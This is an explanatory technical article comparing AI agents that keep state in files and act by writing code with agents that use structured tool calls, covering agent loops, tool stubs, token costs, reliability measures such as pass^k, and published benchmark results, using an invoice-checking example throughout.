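# AI agents that keep their state in files and act by writing code: how they work and whether they are more reliable

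## What a file-and-code agent is, and the case for it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again. Most agents request one tool at a time and keep everything they have found out about the job in the text that the model rereads at each step. A file-and-code agent instead keeps its plans, notes and results as files on disk, and it acts by writing programs or shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system), each of which can use many tools.

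Advocates of the design say that such agents succeed more often, cost less to run, and are easier for people to diagnose and steer. Some of these four claims could be true even if others are false. For example, an agent could cost half as much to run but fail just as often, or it could fail more often but leave a record that lets an engineer see at once what went wrong.

### The agent loop

Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own machine, is a useful example because OpenAI has published how its loop works. Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) that the software around the model first builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a description of the current folder and the user's request. The model reads the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces either a final reply or a request to use a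 tool. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the request and the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a test of an agent is always a test of the harness and model together. This matters for any comparison of agents, because changing the harness may change the score even if the model stays the same.

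Codex sends the full history at every step because the server keeps nothing from the previous one, so the prompt keeps growing. The model's context window limits how many tokens it can read and write, combined, in one step. When a conversation passes a set length, the Codex harness compacts it by replacing the history with a much shorter substitute, then continues the loop. Even well below the limit, the model spends most of its work rereading. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) reports that at Manus, a company with a general-purpose agent, the average ratio of tokens read to tokens written was about 100 to 1.

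Models usually request actions through structured tool calls. *Code Mode*, a 2025 post by Varda and Pai for the internet company Cloudflare, describes how these work. The model first produces a special token, with no equivalent in ordinary text, to mark the start of the call. It then writes a small data object, typically in JSON (a plain-text format made of named fields), that names one tool and gives its arguments, and ends the call with a second special token. The harness pauses the model, reads the object, runs the tool and feeds the result back. Developers have to train models specially to make these calls.

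A code action is a program, whereas a structured call is a tool name and a few fields. The two can overlap, since Codex runs shell commands through a structured call to a tool named `shell`, with the command as its argument. The important difference is how much one action can express. A call to `shell` can start anything the machine will run, while a call to an invoice-lookup tool can only look up an invoice.

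### One job done in two ways

Suppose a company asks an agent to check 400 supplier invoices against its ledger, 100 in each of four sessions, and to list those whose amounts disagree. The agent has two tools. One fetches an invoice by its number and the other finds the matching ledger entry. A tool-calling agent begins with a request such as this:

```json
{"name": "get_invoice", "arguments": {"number": "A-1041"}}
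```

One call brings the invoice into the context, and another brings in the ledger entry. The model compares the two amounts by reading them, and the agent moves on to the next invoice. A session takes 200 calls, and every result passes through the model. The list of mismatches exists only in the conversation, so when the harness compacts the conversation or the session ends, anything on the list that a summary doesn't preserve is lost.

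A file-and-code agent might write this instead:

```python
from pathlib import Path
from tools import get_invoice, find_entry

todo = Path("unchecked.txt").read_text().split()
batch, rest = todo[:100], todo[100:]
found = 0
for number in batch:
    invoice, entry = get_invoice(number), find_entry(number)
    if entry is None or entry["amount"] != invoice["amount"]:
        found += 1
        with open("mismatches.txt", "a") as f:
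            f.write(number + "\n")
Path("unchecked.txt").write_text("\n".join(rest))
print(len(batch), "checked,", found, "mismatches")
```

The two imported functions are tool stubs, small functions that pass a request on to the real tool. The harness runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can access, and the model reads one printed line instead of 200 results. The task state, which is the information needed to continue the job, is stored in two text files that the next session can open. But if the program crashes on the sixtieth invoice, `mismatches.txt` may already hold some entries while `unchecked.txt` still lists the whole batch, so a second run would write those entries again.

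### Two choices with separate histories

Keeping state in files and acting by writing code are separate choices. A tool-calling agent with tools for reading and writing files could keep the same two text files, and an agent that writes programs could keep all its notes in the conversation.

The ideas also arrived separately. *PAL* (program-aided language models; Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) had a model translate a word problem into a Python program and left the calculation to the Python interpreter, which ran the program once, with no loop. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) put the program inside the loop under the name CodeAct, so that the model could read an error message and write a corrected version.

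The idea of keeping state outside the context window came from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk. In *MemGPT*, Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023) treated the context window as the fast memory and external databases as the disk. In their example settings, the harness warns the model when the prompt fills 70% of the window, so that the model can save what matters. At 100%, the harness replaces half the messages with a summary and keeps the originals in searchable storage. The model saves and searches only through structured calls. MemGPT later became the Letta platform, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026).

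Engineering posts in 2025 described how companies were applying both ideas in products. The Manus agent that Ji describes uses the file system as its memory but usually acts through structured calls. Varda and Pai's agent does the reverse. It writes programs in TypeScript, a common web language, and Cloudflare runs each program in a new sandbox that it then discards. Anthropic combined the two ideas in a November 2025 post, with a design that calls tools from code, saves intermediate results to files, and keeps working programs for reuse. Anthropic's and Cloudflare's designs both build on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic warns that agent-written code needs sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring that direct tool calls don't.

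Because the choices are separable, a contest between a full file-and-code agent and a plain tool-calling one cannot show which choice made the difference.

### Five premises

The argument for combining files and code rests on five premises. The first three are that models have learned code and shell commands thoroughly from their training data, that programs combine steps exactly, and that files outlast the context window. These matter for how often the agent succeeds and how much it costs to run. The other two are that people can read both files and programs, which matters for diagnosing failures, and that people can edit both, which matters for steering the agent.

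In their survey *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) summarize much of this as three properties of code. Code is executable, so a model's output becomes an operation with a checkable outcome. It is inspectable, because intermediate steps leave traces that the harness can read and store. And it is stateful, because an evolving program keeps the task's progress in a lasting form that the agent can modify. They add that executability lets the harness verify what the model intended. This is too strong, because running a program shows what it does but not whether anyone wanted that, a question they list among the field's open problems. Their definition of code also includes the tool definitions and interface schemas that structured calls depend on, so the three properties alone cannot distinguish file-and-code agents from agents that use structured calls, and the premises need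 to be tested separately.

Varda and Pai suggest that models are perhaps better at writing code than tool calls because they have seen code from millions of open-source projects, but only a contrived set of tool calls that developers built for training. This is plausible, but developers can reduce the advantage by training on more tool calls. Wang and colleagues saw a hint of that in 2024, when JSON calls did poorly with open models but decently with closed commercial ones. To test the effect of familiarity alone, researchers could request one call to one tool and vary only the format, so that loops and stored variables cannot help. They would have to repeat the test on each generation of models because training practice changes.

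Older evidence suggests that models calculate more accurately when they write code. Gao and colleagues took school-level math word problems and replaced one number in each with a random integer of up to seven digits. They tested Codex, a 2022 OpenAI model that shares its name with the later agent. The change cut its accuracy from 66% to 23% when it reasoned in prose, but only from 72% to 61% when it wrote programs. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the prose reasoning was nearly identical with small and large numbers, so the errors came from the arithmetic. Models calculate far better now, but the advantage of code extends to other mechanical work, such as processing invoices, because a loop applies the same steps to every item.

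The program treats every entry the same way even when that treatment is wrong. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so if the model misread the problem when it wrote the code, nothing at this stage catches the mistake. The invoice program compares amounts and ignores currencies, so it would match a 500-euro invoice to a 500-dollar entry every time. A model reading the entries one by one might catch that on some invoices and miss it on others. Uniformity helps only if the program is right. If exact combination matters, the advantage of code should be small for a single call and grow with the number of steps in a task.

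*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the limited context window as a continuity problem and compares outside memory to a shopping list, which replaces recall with the easier task of recognition. Ji makes a more practical case for files, arguing that any irreversible compression carries risk because nobody can predict which observation will matter ten steps later. Manus therefore drops the text of web pages and documents from the context but keeps their addresses and paths. In the MemGPT experiments, GPT-4 answered 32.1% of questions about earlier conversations correctly from a summary, and 92.5% when it could search the full history through MemGPT. That history was in a database, so the result supports outside storage but provides little evidence about files in particular. Outside storage can also fail through what *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*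 (2026) calls "memory blindness", in which the agent does not know that the fact it needs exists. An experimenter could test persistence by stopping agents halfway through a job and restarting them with an empty context, giving some their files, some a summary and some neither.

Anyone can open and read `mismatches.txt`, but a user cannot read the encrypted item that Codex's current compaction method returns to preserve the model's understanding of the conversation. A log of structured calls is readable too, and perhaps easier to scan, since each entry names one tool and its arguments, while the invoice program packs 200 calls into a dozen lines. Files and programs also don't show why the model chose as it did, and Fu and colleagues expressly exclude a model's internal reasoning from what they count as code. A fair comparison would require giving engineers failed runs with known causes from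 both kinds of agent, then measuring how often and how quickly the engineers find those causes.

State kept in a conversation is most awkward to edit. Ji advises against altering earlier entries in the context, because providers reuse stored computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt and, in his Claude Sonnet example, charged a tenth of the normal price for it. Changing one token invalidates the stored computation from that point on. With files, an accountant who knows that differences under one euro are rounding can add a line to a notes file before the next session, or change the comparison in the saved program. Changing the program is more reliable, since the interpreter will apply the new condition, whereas a note has an effect only if the agent opens the file and follows it. To test such edits, one could change one line, rerun the job many times, and count how often the behaviour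 changes as intended and how often something else changes with it.

### Success rate and reliability

"Reliable" is a loose word in this debate. An agent's success rate is the share of its attempts that succeed, averaged over tasks. Its reliability is how consistently it succeeds when someone repeats the same task. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test built on simulated customer service, proposed a measure of this called pass^k: the chance that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If p is the chance of success on one try at a given task, then

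pass^k = the mean over tasks of p^k.

The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Two imaginary agents with the same success rate on four tasks show how far the measures can diverge:

| Agent | p on each of the four tasks | Success rate | pass^3 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 75% | 42% | 98% |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

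A company that checks invoices every month would prefer agent B and hand the fourth task to a person. Someone who can run an agent three times and recognise the right answer would prefer A. The formulas in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) imply that pass^k is never lower than the average success rate raised to the power k, and that it is higher when tasks differ in difficulty. In the original τ-bench results, for example, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks at the first try. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed the same task eight times in a row about 2% of the time. The measured figure was about 25%, so it solved some tasks nearly always and others seldom.

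Researchers don't know p in practice, so they estimate it from repeated runs. With c successes in n runs, the unbiased estimate of p^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. For four successes in five runs and k = 3, that is 4/10, or 40%. Cubing the observed 80% would give 51%, but this method overstates reliability on average. The unbiased estimate assumes that earlier runs leave nothing behind. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states this condition, which agents that keep files can easily violate. If the agent finds the first run's `mismatches.txt` during its second run of the invoice job, it is no longer repeating the same task. Testers therefore have to restore the folder before each run, unless they want to measure learning.

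Real agents complete many more tasks at least once than they complete every time. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each of a set of desktop tasks. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and all ten times on about 36%. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash attempted each task in one group of 48 three times. It was right at least once on 54% of them and all three times on 31%.

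Files and code may not fix some of this unreliability. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave three smaller models a fixed plan to reuse on every run, like a saved plan file, and removed the randomness from the models' choice of words. The share of tasks solved in all three runs barely changed for two of the models. For the third it rose from 12.5% to 18.8%, but removing the randomness alone produced nearly as large a gain. Rewriting ambiguous instructions helped more, raising GPT-5's share from 45% to 58%. These agents worked by operating a screen, so the results do not transfer directly to file-and-code agents, but they are some evidence that a written plan is not enough to make an agent consistent.

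Better models have not closed the gap by themselves either. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that accuracy had improved greatly but reliability only slightly. Their definition of reliability is broader than pass^k and includes, for example, robustness to rephrased instructions and well-judged confidence. An agent that fails every time gets full marks on their measure of consistent outcomes. They used only one harness for each of their two benchmarks, so their results do not show how much difference another harness would make.

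## How an agent calls its tools from a program

Structured calls and code actions can use the same tools, but with code actions, tool results stay out of the model's context unless the program prints them. This accounts for most of the savings and several of the failures.

### One code action, step by step

Suppose an agent has twenty invoices left to check, and an earlier program has saved their ledger entries in `ledger.json`. The agent needs to call one tool, `get_invoice`, twenty times.

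An MCP server publishes a name, a short description and a schema for each of its tools. The schema lists the arguments the tool accepts and their types. The harness turns this information into a stub, which in Python might look like this:

```python
def get_invoice(number: str) -> dict:
    """Fetch one supplier invoice by its number.

    Returns {"number": str, "amount": float,
             "currency": str, "notes": str}.
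    """
    return call_tool("get_invoice", {"number": number})
```

To write a working program, the model needs everything except the last line, which passes the request out of the sandbox.

The part that begins "Returns" is easy to leave out, because many servers don't declare what their tools return. In Varda and Pai's example stubs, the result is an object that may have any fields. A missing description hardly matters with structured calls, since the model reads each result before using it, but a model writing a program has to name the field `amount` before it has seen an invoice.

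Agents can fail more often when stubs don't describe the data a tool returns. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, built a mock company with 42 tools and gave three open-weight models 119 tasks, once with stubs that described the returned data and once with stubs that said only "dictionary or list". Without the descriptions, success fell from 89% to 66% for Gemma-4-26B and from 56% to 16% for Nemotron-3-Nano. Qwen3.8-27B, the strongest of the three, performed about the same either way. Gemma and Nemotron did better with the full stubs than with structured calls, but worse with the bare ones, so an experiment that compares code with structured calls may partly measure how well someone wrote the stubs. Rai wrote the descriptions by hand and tuned them on similar tasks, so software-generated descriptions may help less.

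Once the model has the stub, it can write the program:

```python
import json
from pathlib import Path
from tools import get_invoice

ledger = json.loads(Path("ledger.json").read_text())
mismatches = []
for number, entry in ledger.items():
    invoice = get_invoice(number)
    if (invoice["amount"] != entry["amount"]
            or invoice["currency"] != entry["currency"]):
        mismatches.append(number)
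print(len(ledger), "checked; mismatches:", mismatches)
```

Unlike the earlier invoice program, this one compares currencies as well as amounts. The model sends the program to the harness as the argument of one structured call, the way Codex sends shell commands.

The harness starts the program in the sandbox. When the program reaches `get_invoice`, it pauses. Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) describes this process in codemode-lite, an open-source server the software company built to test the idea. The stub sends out a short JSON message with an ID number. Software outside the sandbox reads the message, calls the real tool using keys that never enter the sandbox, and sends the result back under the same ID. The program then continues.

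In Anthropic's hosted version, the sandbox runs on Anthropic's machines, while the tools may run on a customer's. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Programmatic tool calling*, the customer's application receives an ordinary structured request each time the code pauses, with an extra field identifying the program that made it. The application can therefore still log or refuse each request, but the model doesn't write the requests or read their results. If a result takes more than about four minutes to arrive, the line of code waiting for it raises a timeout error, and the model can read that error and try again.

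After twenty such exchanges the program ends, and the model receives one line, perhaps `20 checked; mismatches: ['A-1047', 'A-1052']`. If the program crashes, the model receives the error message and anything the program had already printed. In one of Red Hat's tests, three tool calls returned 5,984 characters to the program, which passed 147 of them to the model.

### Finding the right stubs

An agent may have access to thousands of tools. The simplest way to present them is to list every stub in the prompt, as Varda and Pai's first version did. Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* recommends this for a manageable set of tools. Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) reports that the company has also made code actions the default in its portals, which put several MCP servers behind one address. Listing every stub means the model can't miss one because a search failed,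 but it rereads all of them at every step, including the ones it never uses.

Anthropic's 2025 design puts the stubs in files instead. Each server has a folder under `./servers/`, with one file per tool. To copy a document from Google Drive into a sales database, the model lists the folders and opens only `getDocument.ts` and `updateRecord.ts`. The method needs no special search software, but it depends on the model's ability to navigate a file system. In a test by Patel, Sen and colleagues (*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, 2026), accuracy with file browsing fell by an average of 32 percentage points when irrelevant tools surrounded the right ones.

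Other designs offer a search function. Red Hat's engineers at first listed only tool names in the prompt, but with dozens of tools even the names took up a lot of space. They replaced the list with three functions that a program can call to list the tools, search them by keyword, and get the full schema of one tool.

Cloudflare's interface for programmers (its API) has more than 2,500 operations. Carey's *Code Mode: give agents an entire API in 1,000 tokens* describes a server that lets agents use them through just two tools, `search` and `execute`. The model first writes a program that runs in `search` and filters the API's documentation, for example by keeping only operations whose address contains "rulesets". The sandbox holds the full documentation and returns the few matching entries. The model then writes a second program, which runs in `execute` and calls those operations. In Carey's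 example, an agent looks up a website's defences against a flood of malicious traffic in four tool calls.

Agents that use structured calls can search for tools too. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a search tool that loads ordinary tool definitions only when the model needs them. In its example with more than 50 tools, this reduces the context used before any work begins from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700, without the agent writing code. Comparing a code agent that can search with a tool-calling agent that must load every definition therefore doesn't separate the effect of code from the effect of search.

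### What remains when a program ends

Agents with identical stubs can still differ in how much state carries over from one program to the next. When each program runs in a fresh process, nothing from earlier programs remains in memory. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a strict version of this, in which each program gets a new JavaScript runtime with no variables from earlier programs and no general-purpose file system. Each program must therefore finish its stage of the work or print what the next program will need.

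A persistent interpreter keeps its variables between actions, like a notebook in which each action is a new cell. If one program stores twenty invoices in a variable, the next can use them without fetching them again, and the model never has to read them. *CaveAgent* (Ran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) extends this by letting the surrounding software place live objects, such as tables or database connections, in the interpreter and take them out again without turning them into text. It reports a 28.4% reduction in total token use, but this doesn't isolate the effect of persistence, because CodeAct, which it is compared with, also keeps its variables.

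Red Hat built both kinds. Its persistent container takes about two seconds to start and then responds at once, while its fresh process takes about 0.7 seconds every time, so the container takes less time in total once the agent has run three programs. Red Hat prefers the container for almost every purpose and keeps the fresh process for machines that cannot run containers.

The drawback of persistence is that a program's behaviour depends on what ran before it. Suppose the variable `ledger` still holds last month's entries because the program that should have replaced them crashed. The next program will compare this month's invoices with last month's ledger and report no error. In a fresh process, it would stop because `ledger` would not exist. Variables are also lost if the interpreter crashes, but the list of mismatches would survive if it were saved to a file on storage that outlasts the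 sandbox. Anthropic's hosted version lets the developer choose whether to reuse a container. Each request starts a new container unless it includes the ID of an earlier one, and a container can last up to 30 days.

### Counting the tokens

Because the model rereads its context at every step, it pays for each result again on every later step. Let P be the number of tokens in the prompt and tool definitions, k the number of calls, and r the number of tokens in each result. An agent that makes one call per turn runs the model k + 1 times, once for each request and once for the final answer. It reads P tokens the first time, P + r the second, P + 2r the third, and so on up to P + kr. The total is

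(k + 1)P + r·k(k + 1)/2.

With 20 calls, a 15,000-token prompt and 2,000 tokens per result, the prompt accounts for 315,000 tokens and the results for 420,000, for a total of 735,000. This excludes the short text of the requests.

Many models can instead request several structured calls in one turn. The model then runs only twice, reading 15,000 tokens the first time and 55,000 the second. A code agent might start with a 3,000-token prompt, write a 600-token program and receive 400 tokens of output. Its model would read 3,000 tokens on the first run and 4,000 on the second.

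| How the agent makes 20 calls | Tokens read | Equivalent at full price, if rereading costs a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One structured call per turn | 735,000 | 123,000 |
| All structured calls in one turn | 70,000 | 56,500 |
| One program | 7,000 | 4,300 |

These figures are illustrative. The last column applies the caching discount from Ji's example, which lowers the price of repeated tokens but doesn't change the token count. The discount helps the first agent most, because 680,000 of its 735,000 tokens are repeats. The column leaves out the price of the tokens that the model writes and any premium that providers charge for storing new text.

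The second row is often a better baseline than the first, because the developer may be able to turn on parallel calls. Anthropic's documentation illustrates the savings with a check of twenty employees' expenses. It counts twenty separate round trips for the traditional approach, although the lookups are independent and could run in parallel. Agents do sometimes make independent calls one at a time. The models did so in the benchmarks of *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025), where failed calls made the prompt grow further.

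The prompts in the table also differ in length. With a 3,000-token prompt, the agent that makes parallel calls would read 46,000 tokens instead of 70,000. Tool search can provide that part of the saving without any code. If the prompts are equal, a program uses fewer tokens than parallel calls only when the results it keeps out of the context, kr tokens, are longer than the program and its output combined. Here the results total 40,000 tokens, and the program and its output total 1,000. With three results of 200 tokens each, the program would keep out only 600 tokens and add 1,000, so it would use more tokens than parallel calls.

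Searching and debugging add steps. If the code agent first uses 500 tokens to find its stub, its total rises from 7,000 to 11,000. If instead its first program fails and it writes a second of the same length, the total is 12,000.

### What companies and researchers have reported

The best-known figure for token savings comes from Anthropic's 2025 post, which describes an agent with many tools that copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into Salesforce, a customer database. Anthropic reports that token use falls from 150,000 to 2,000, or by 98.7%, if the agent opens only the stub files it needs. This is an example rather than a benchmark, and Anthropic reports no set of tasks, success rate or count of the extra steps spent browsing. The documentation for mcp-use, a library for connecting agents to MCP servers, nevertheless presents it as a research finding that code execution cuts context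 use by "up to 98.7%".

Cloudflare's largest saving counts only the tokens used to define tools. Carey calculated that describing every operation in the company's interface as a separate tool would take 1.17 million tokens, against about 1,000 for the two tools `search` and `execute`. No agent ran with the full set of definitions, because it was more than the models of the time could read, and the figure of 1,000 excludes whatever the agent goes on to search for. In *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, Varda, Pai and Gupta report a smaller saving of 81% from turning an MCP server's tools into TypeScript stubs.

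Red Hat did run a task. An agent built on Claude Opus did the same job, which involved searching, scheduling and work on a code repository, once with direct calls to 38 tools and once through codemode-lite. Red Hat reports a 53% reduction in "token overhead", but this matches none of the measurements it publishes:

| Measurement | Direct calls | Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context at the first turn | 41,205 | 26,635 | −35% |
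| Largest context | 49,697 | 36,518 | −27% |
| Tokens newly stored in the cache | 321,053 | 119,804 | −63% |
| Turns | 21 | 25 | +19% |
| Tool calls | 10 | 15 | +50% |

The code agent had a smaller context but took more turns, partly because it had to look up its tools and retry some calls. None of the direct agent's calls failed. If each context grew steadily from its first size to its largest, the code agent read only about 17% fewer tokens in total. The drop in newly stored tokens may affect the bill more, since providers charge extra for those. Because the test covered only one task, it is better evidence of where the savings and costs arise than of their usual size.

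Rai's experiment gives firmer numbers. Across the 119 tasks, writing programs cut tokens per task by 70% for Gemma, 84% for Qwen and 90% for Nemotron, compared with loading all 42 tool definitions and using structured calls. The shorter tool list and the code each contributed to the savings. When a small model picked out the relevant tools beforehand, Qwen's structured calls used 15,099 tokens per task instead of 26,602, and programs with the same chosen tools used 5,703.

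The gap widened as Rai added tools, though these figures come from only ten tasks. With 200 tools, Qwen used about 148,000 tokens per task with structured calls and 7,800 with code. With 2,000 tools, the tool definitions no longer fitted in Qwen's context window, but the code agent, which could search, used about 12,000 tokens and completed nine of the ten tasks.

The savings shrink or disappear on other work. Anthropic's documentation reports 38% fewer billed input tokens on a set of project-management tasks with 75 tools, but about 8% higher cost on τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service test τ-bench, where the agent usually makes only one or two calls per turn. Accuracy did not change in either case. Patel and colleagues found that programs became cheaper than parallel structured calls only above about 26 calls. Their tools echoed the arguments, so there were no large results for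 a program to keep out of the context. The savings came from replacing a long list of calls with a loop, and it took many calls to offset the longer instructions.

### One bug can spoil every item

Code also changes how errors accumulate. When an agent makes structured calls, the model has to carry information correctly from each result to the next step. In Anthropic's transcript example, the model reads the whole transcript from one tool and then writes it out for another. With invoices, it has to read each amount and compare it with the right ledger entry.

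If the model gets each of these hand-offs right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. On average, 19.8 of the twenty invoices are correct.

If the model writes a correct program 95% of the time, and any bug makes the answer wrong for every invoice, then all twenty answers are right 95% of the time, which is better than 82%. But the average number of right answers is 0.95 × 20 = 19, which is worse than 19.8. The program is more likely to get all twenty right if it is correct more than 82% of the time, but it gets more right on average only if it is correct more than 99% of the time.

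Which measure matters depends on the job. An accountant signing off a complete list needs every item to be right. Someone who wants a rough estimate of how many invoices disagree might prefer a few scattered errors to a small chance of a worthless answer. If every item must be right, the advantage of code grows with the length of the list. With 100 invoices, the chance that all 100 hand-offs are correct falls to 37%, while the program's chance stays at 95% if the extra invoices contain nothing unusual.

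Real errors are less tidy than this. A model that misreads one European amount, taking 1.250 for one and a quarter, will probably misread the others, so its hand-offs aren't independent. A bug may affect only the invoices that lack a currency. A bug may also be easier to notice than scattered mistakes, since most people would be suspicious of a report that all twenty invoices disagree. A bug that hides every mismatch is more dangerous, because the report shows no problems.

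### What tracebacks and tests add

When a Python program crashes, it prints a traceback, which names the error and the line where it happened. If the tool calls the field `total` instead of `amount`, the invoice program stops with `KeyError: 'amount'` at its first comparison. The model can then print one invoice, see the right name and correct the program. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the agent rewrites and reruns the program until the program succeeds or the agent reaches a retry limit.

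Letting code agents retry greatly changes what a test of them measures. In the experiment by Patel and colleagues, three OpenAI models, the newest from March 2026, often wrote the two characters `\n` where a line break should have been. Any program longer than one line then failed with a syntax error. The harness ended each task after one program, so the models could not respond to the error message. A second attempt might have fixed many of these failures, although the instructions had already told the models to use real line breaks.

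A traceback appears only when a bug stops the program. The earlier invoice program, which ignored currencies, would have run to the end without an error. A test can catch such a bug before the program runs on the full batch. The agent could first run the comparison on three invented pairs with known answers: one that matches, one with a different amount, and one with the same amount in a different currency. The third pair would expose the bug. But the model has to include that case, and if it left currencies out of the program, it may also leave them out of the test.

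In the calculation above, the program is wrong 5% of the time. If three in five of those faulty programs produce a traceback and the model repairs all of the ones that do, the final program is correct 98% of the time, which gives an average of 19.6 correct invoices. To match the average of 19.8 from structured calls, the model would have to repair four in five faulty programs, using both tracebacks and tests.

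An agent can safely fix and rerun a failed program only if repeating the program's calls does no harm. Reading an invoice twice is harmless, but a program that crashes while paying the twelfth invoice may pay the first eleven again when it is rerun. OpenAI advises developers to make tools idempotent where possible, meaning that a repeated call has no further effect. With structured calls, the agent can retry the twelfth payment alone. A program can do that too, but only if it handles each payment's errors separately and records which payments went through.

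### Results the model has not seen

A program can respond to its results only in ways the model planned before the program ran, such as with a branch for invoices that have no ledger entry. Suppose a note on one invoice says that the invoice replaces an earlier one, which the supplier will cancel. The amounts match, so the program counts the invoice as correct and discards the note. A model that read the invoice might have realized that the company was about to pay twice.

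OpenAI tells developers to use direct calls when each result needs "fresh model judgment", and Anthropic lists the same kind of work as a weak fit for code. A program cannot skip the model's steps if the model has to think about each result before choosing the next call. Felendler and colleagues saw signs of this when they compared the two methods on ten MCP servers. Quality was similar on most tasks, but open-ended work with text from sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit sometimes went better when the model read each result before continuing. Code suited calculation and unit conversion. When a program was based on a wrong assumption, the agent had to rewrite the whole program, whereas a tool-calling agent could change its approach at the next step.

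An agent can combine the two by having the program compare all twenty invoices and print the notes on any invoice that has them. The model then reads two or three notes instead of twenty full records. This takes one more line of code: `if invoice["notes"]: print(number, invoice["notes"])`. To write that line, the model must know that invoices have a `notes` field, either from the stub's description or because the agent looked at a complete invoice first.

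## Measured differences between code and structured tool calls

Since 2024, researchers have compared code actions with structured calls on the same tasks. Code usually does better when a task needs several tools whose results feed into one another, and the two perform similarly when it needs a single call. The gap varies widely, largely because the experiments changed different things.

### CodeAct in 2024

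Wang and colleagues tested 17 models in two experiments. In the first, each model had to call one tool once, writing the call as a line of Python, a JSON object or text in a fixed format. This mainly tested how well the model knew each format.

No format was consistently the most accurate. Code was the most accurate for eight of the 17 models. The strongest model, a late-2023 version of GPT-4, got 82.7% of the calls right in JSON and 76.7% in Python.

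The second experiment used 82 handwritten tasks in areas such as finance, travel planning and web browsing. Most tasks needed several calls to several tools, and a model using code could now write loops and conditions and pass one tool's result to another. The same GPT-4 solved 61 tasks (74.4%) with code and 43 (52.4%) with JSON. It averaged 5.5 turns with code and 7.6 with JSON. Code had the highest success rate, or tied for it, with 12 of the 17 models.

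GPT-4 therefore did worse with code on single calls but much better with code on combined calls. This supports the premise that programs help by combining steps exactly, but gives little support to the premise that models know code better than JSON.

The rules of the second experiment probably widened the gap. Each agent had at most ten turns, and an agent using JSON used one for every call, so it could not finish a task that needed a dozen calls. An agent that submitted a wrong answer could also try again if it had turns left, which gave more chances to agents that worked in fewer turns. Today, parallel structured calls would remove part of this handicap. The open models of the time were also too weak for their results to show much. The best of them solved 15.9% of the tasks, using JSON.

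### Newer models, but tools without real results

Patel and colleagues compared the two formats on 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026. They used 309 items from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that gives a model a request and some functions, then checks whether it calls the right functions with the right arguments.

Code and JSON still had similar scores on single calls. On the simplest items, code averaged 89.5% across the models and JSON averaged 86.1%. On simple items taken from real users' requests, both averaged about 76%.

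Over all 309 items, ten models scored higher with code than with structured tool calls, three scored lower, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the same. The average across models was slightly lower with code, at 77.0% against 78.6%, because the three models that did worse lost between 20 and 27 percentage points, while the largest gain was 10.6.

Those three models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini. They often wrote `\n` instead of a real line break, which made their longer programs fail. Without them, the published scores average 82.3% for code and 78.0% for JSON.

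A developer who has chosen a model that writes working programs can expect results close to the second average, while one who must support whatever model a customer picks may see results closer to the first.

Patel and colleagues conclude that success with code depends on which generation a model belongs to, but the line-break problem follows release dates less closely. GPT-5-nano, released in August 2025, wrote correct line breaks, while GPT-5.4-mini, released seven months later, failed to under the same instructions. A recent release date therefore doesn't remove the need to test a particular model.

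The experiment's larger limit is that its tools only echoed their arguments. A call for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 and a height of 5 returned only the base and the height. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can write correct calls, but not whether it can use what the tools return. It would not detect, for example, a program that looked for the wrong field in a returned invoice.

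### Long chains, many calls and crowded prompts

The missing results matter most for chains, in which one call depends on the result of another. One of the 52 chain tasks is to find the circumference of a circle with a radius of 7, then the perimeter of a square whose sides are that length. The first function never returned a circumference, so the model's program calculated `2 * math.pi * 7` itself and passed the answer to the second function. This worked because the model could produce the formula, but it would have had no way to calculate the amount on an invoice.

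With that caveat, Patel and colleagues report that code was 18.8 points more accurate than JSON on chains of 12 or more calls. Across chains of all lengths, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.2% with code and 80.8% with JSON. But overall, six models did better with code, seven did better with JSON, and one tied. JSON had the higher average, at 87.9% against 85.3%, mainly because line-break errors cut GPT-4.1's score from 98.1% with JSON to 40.4% with code. Without GPT-4.1, code was ahead by less than two points.

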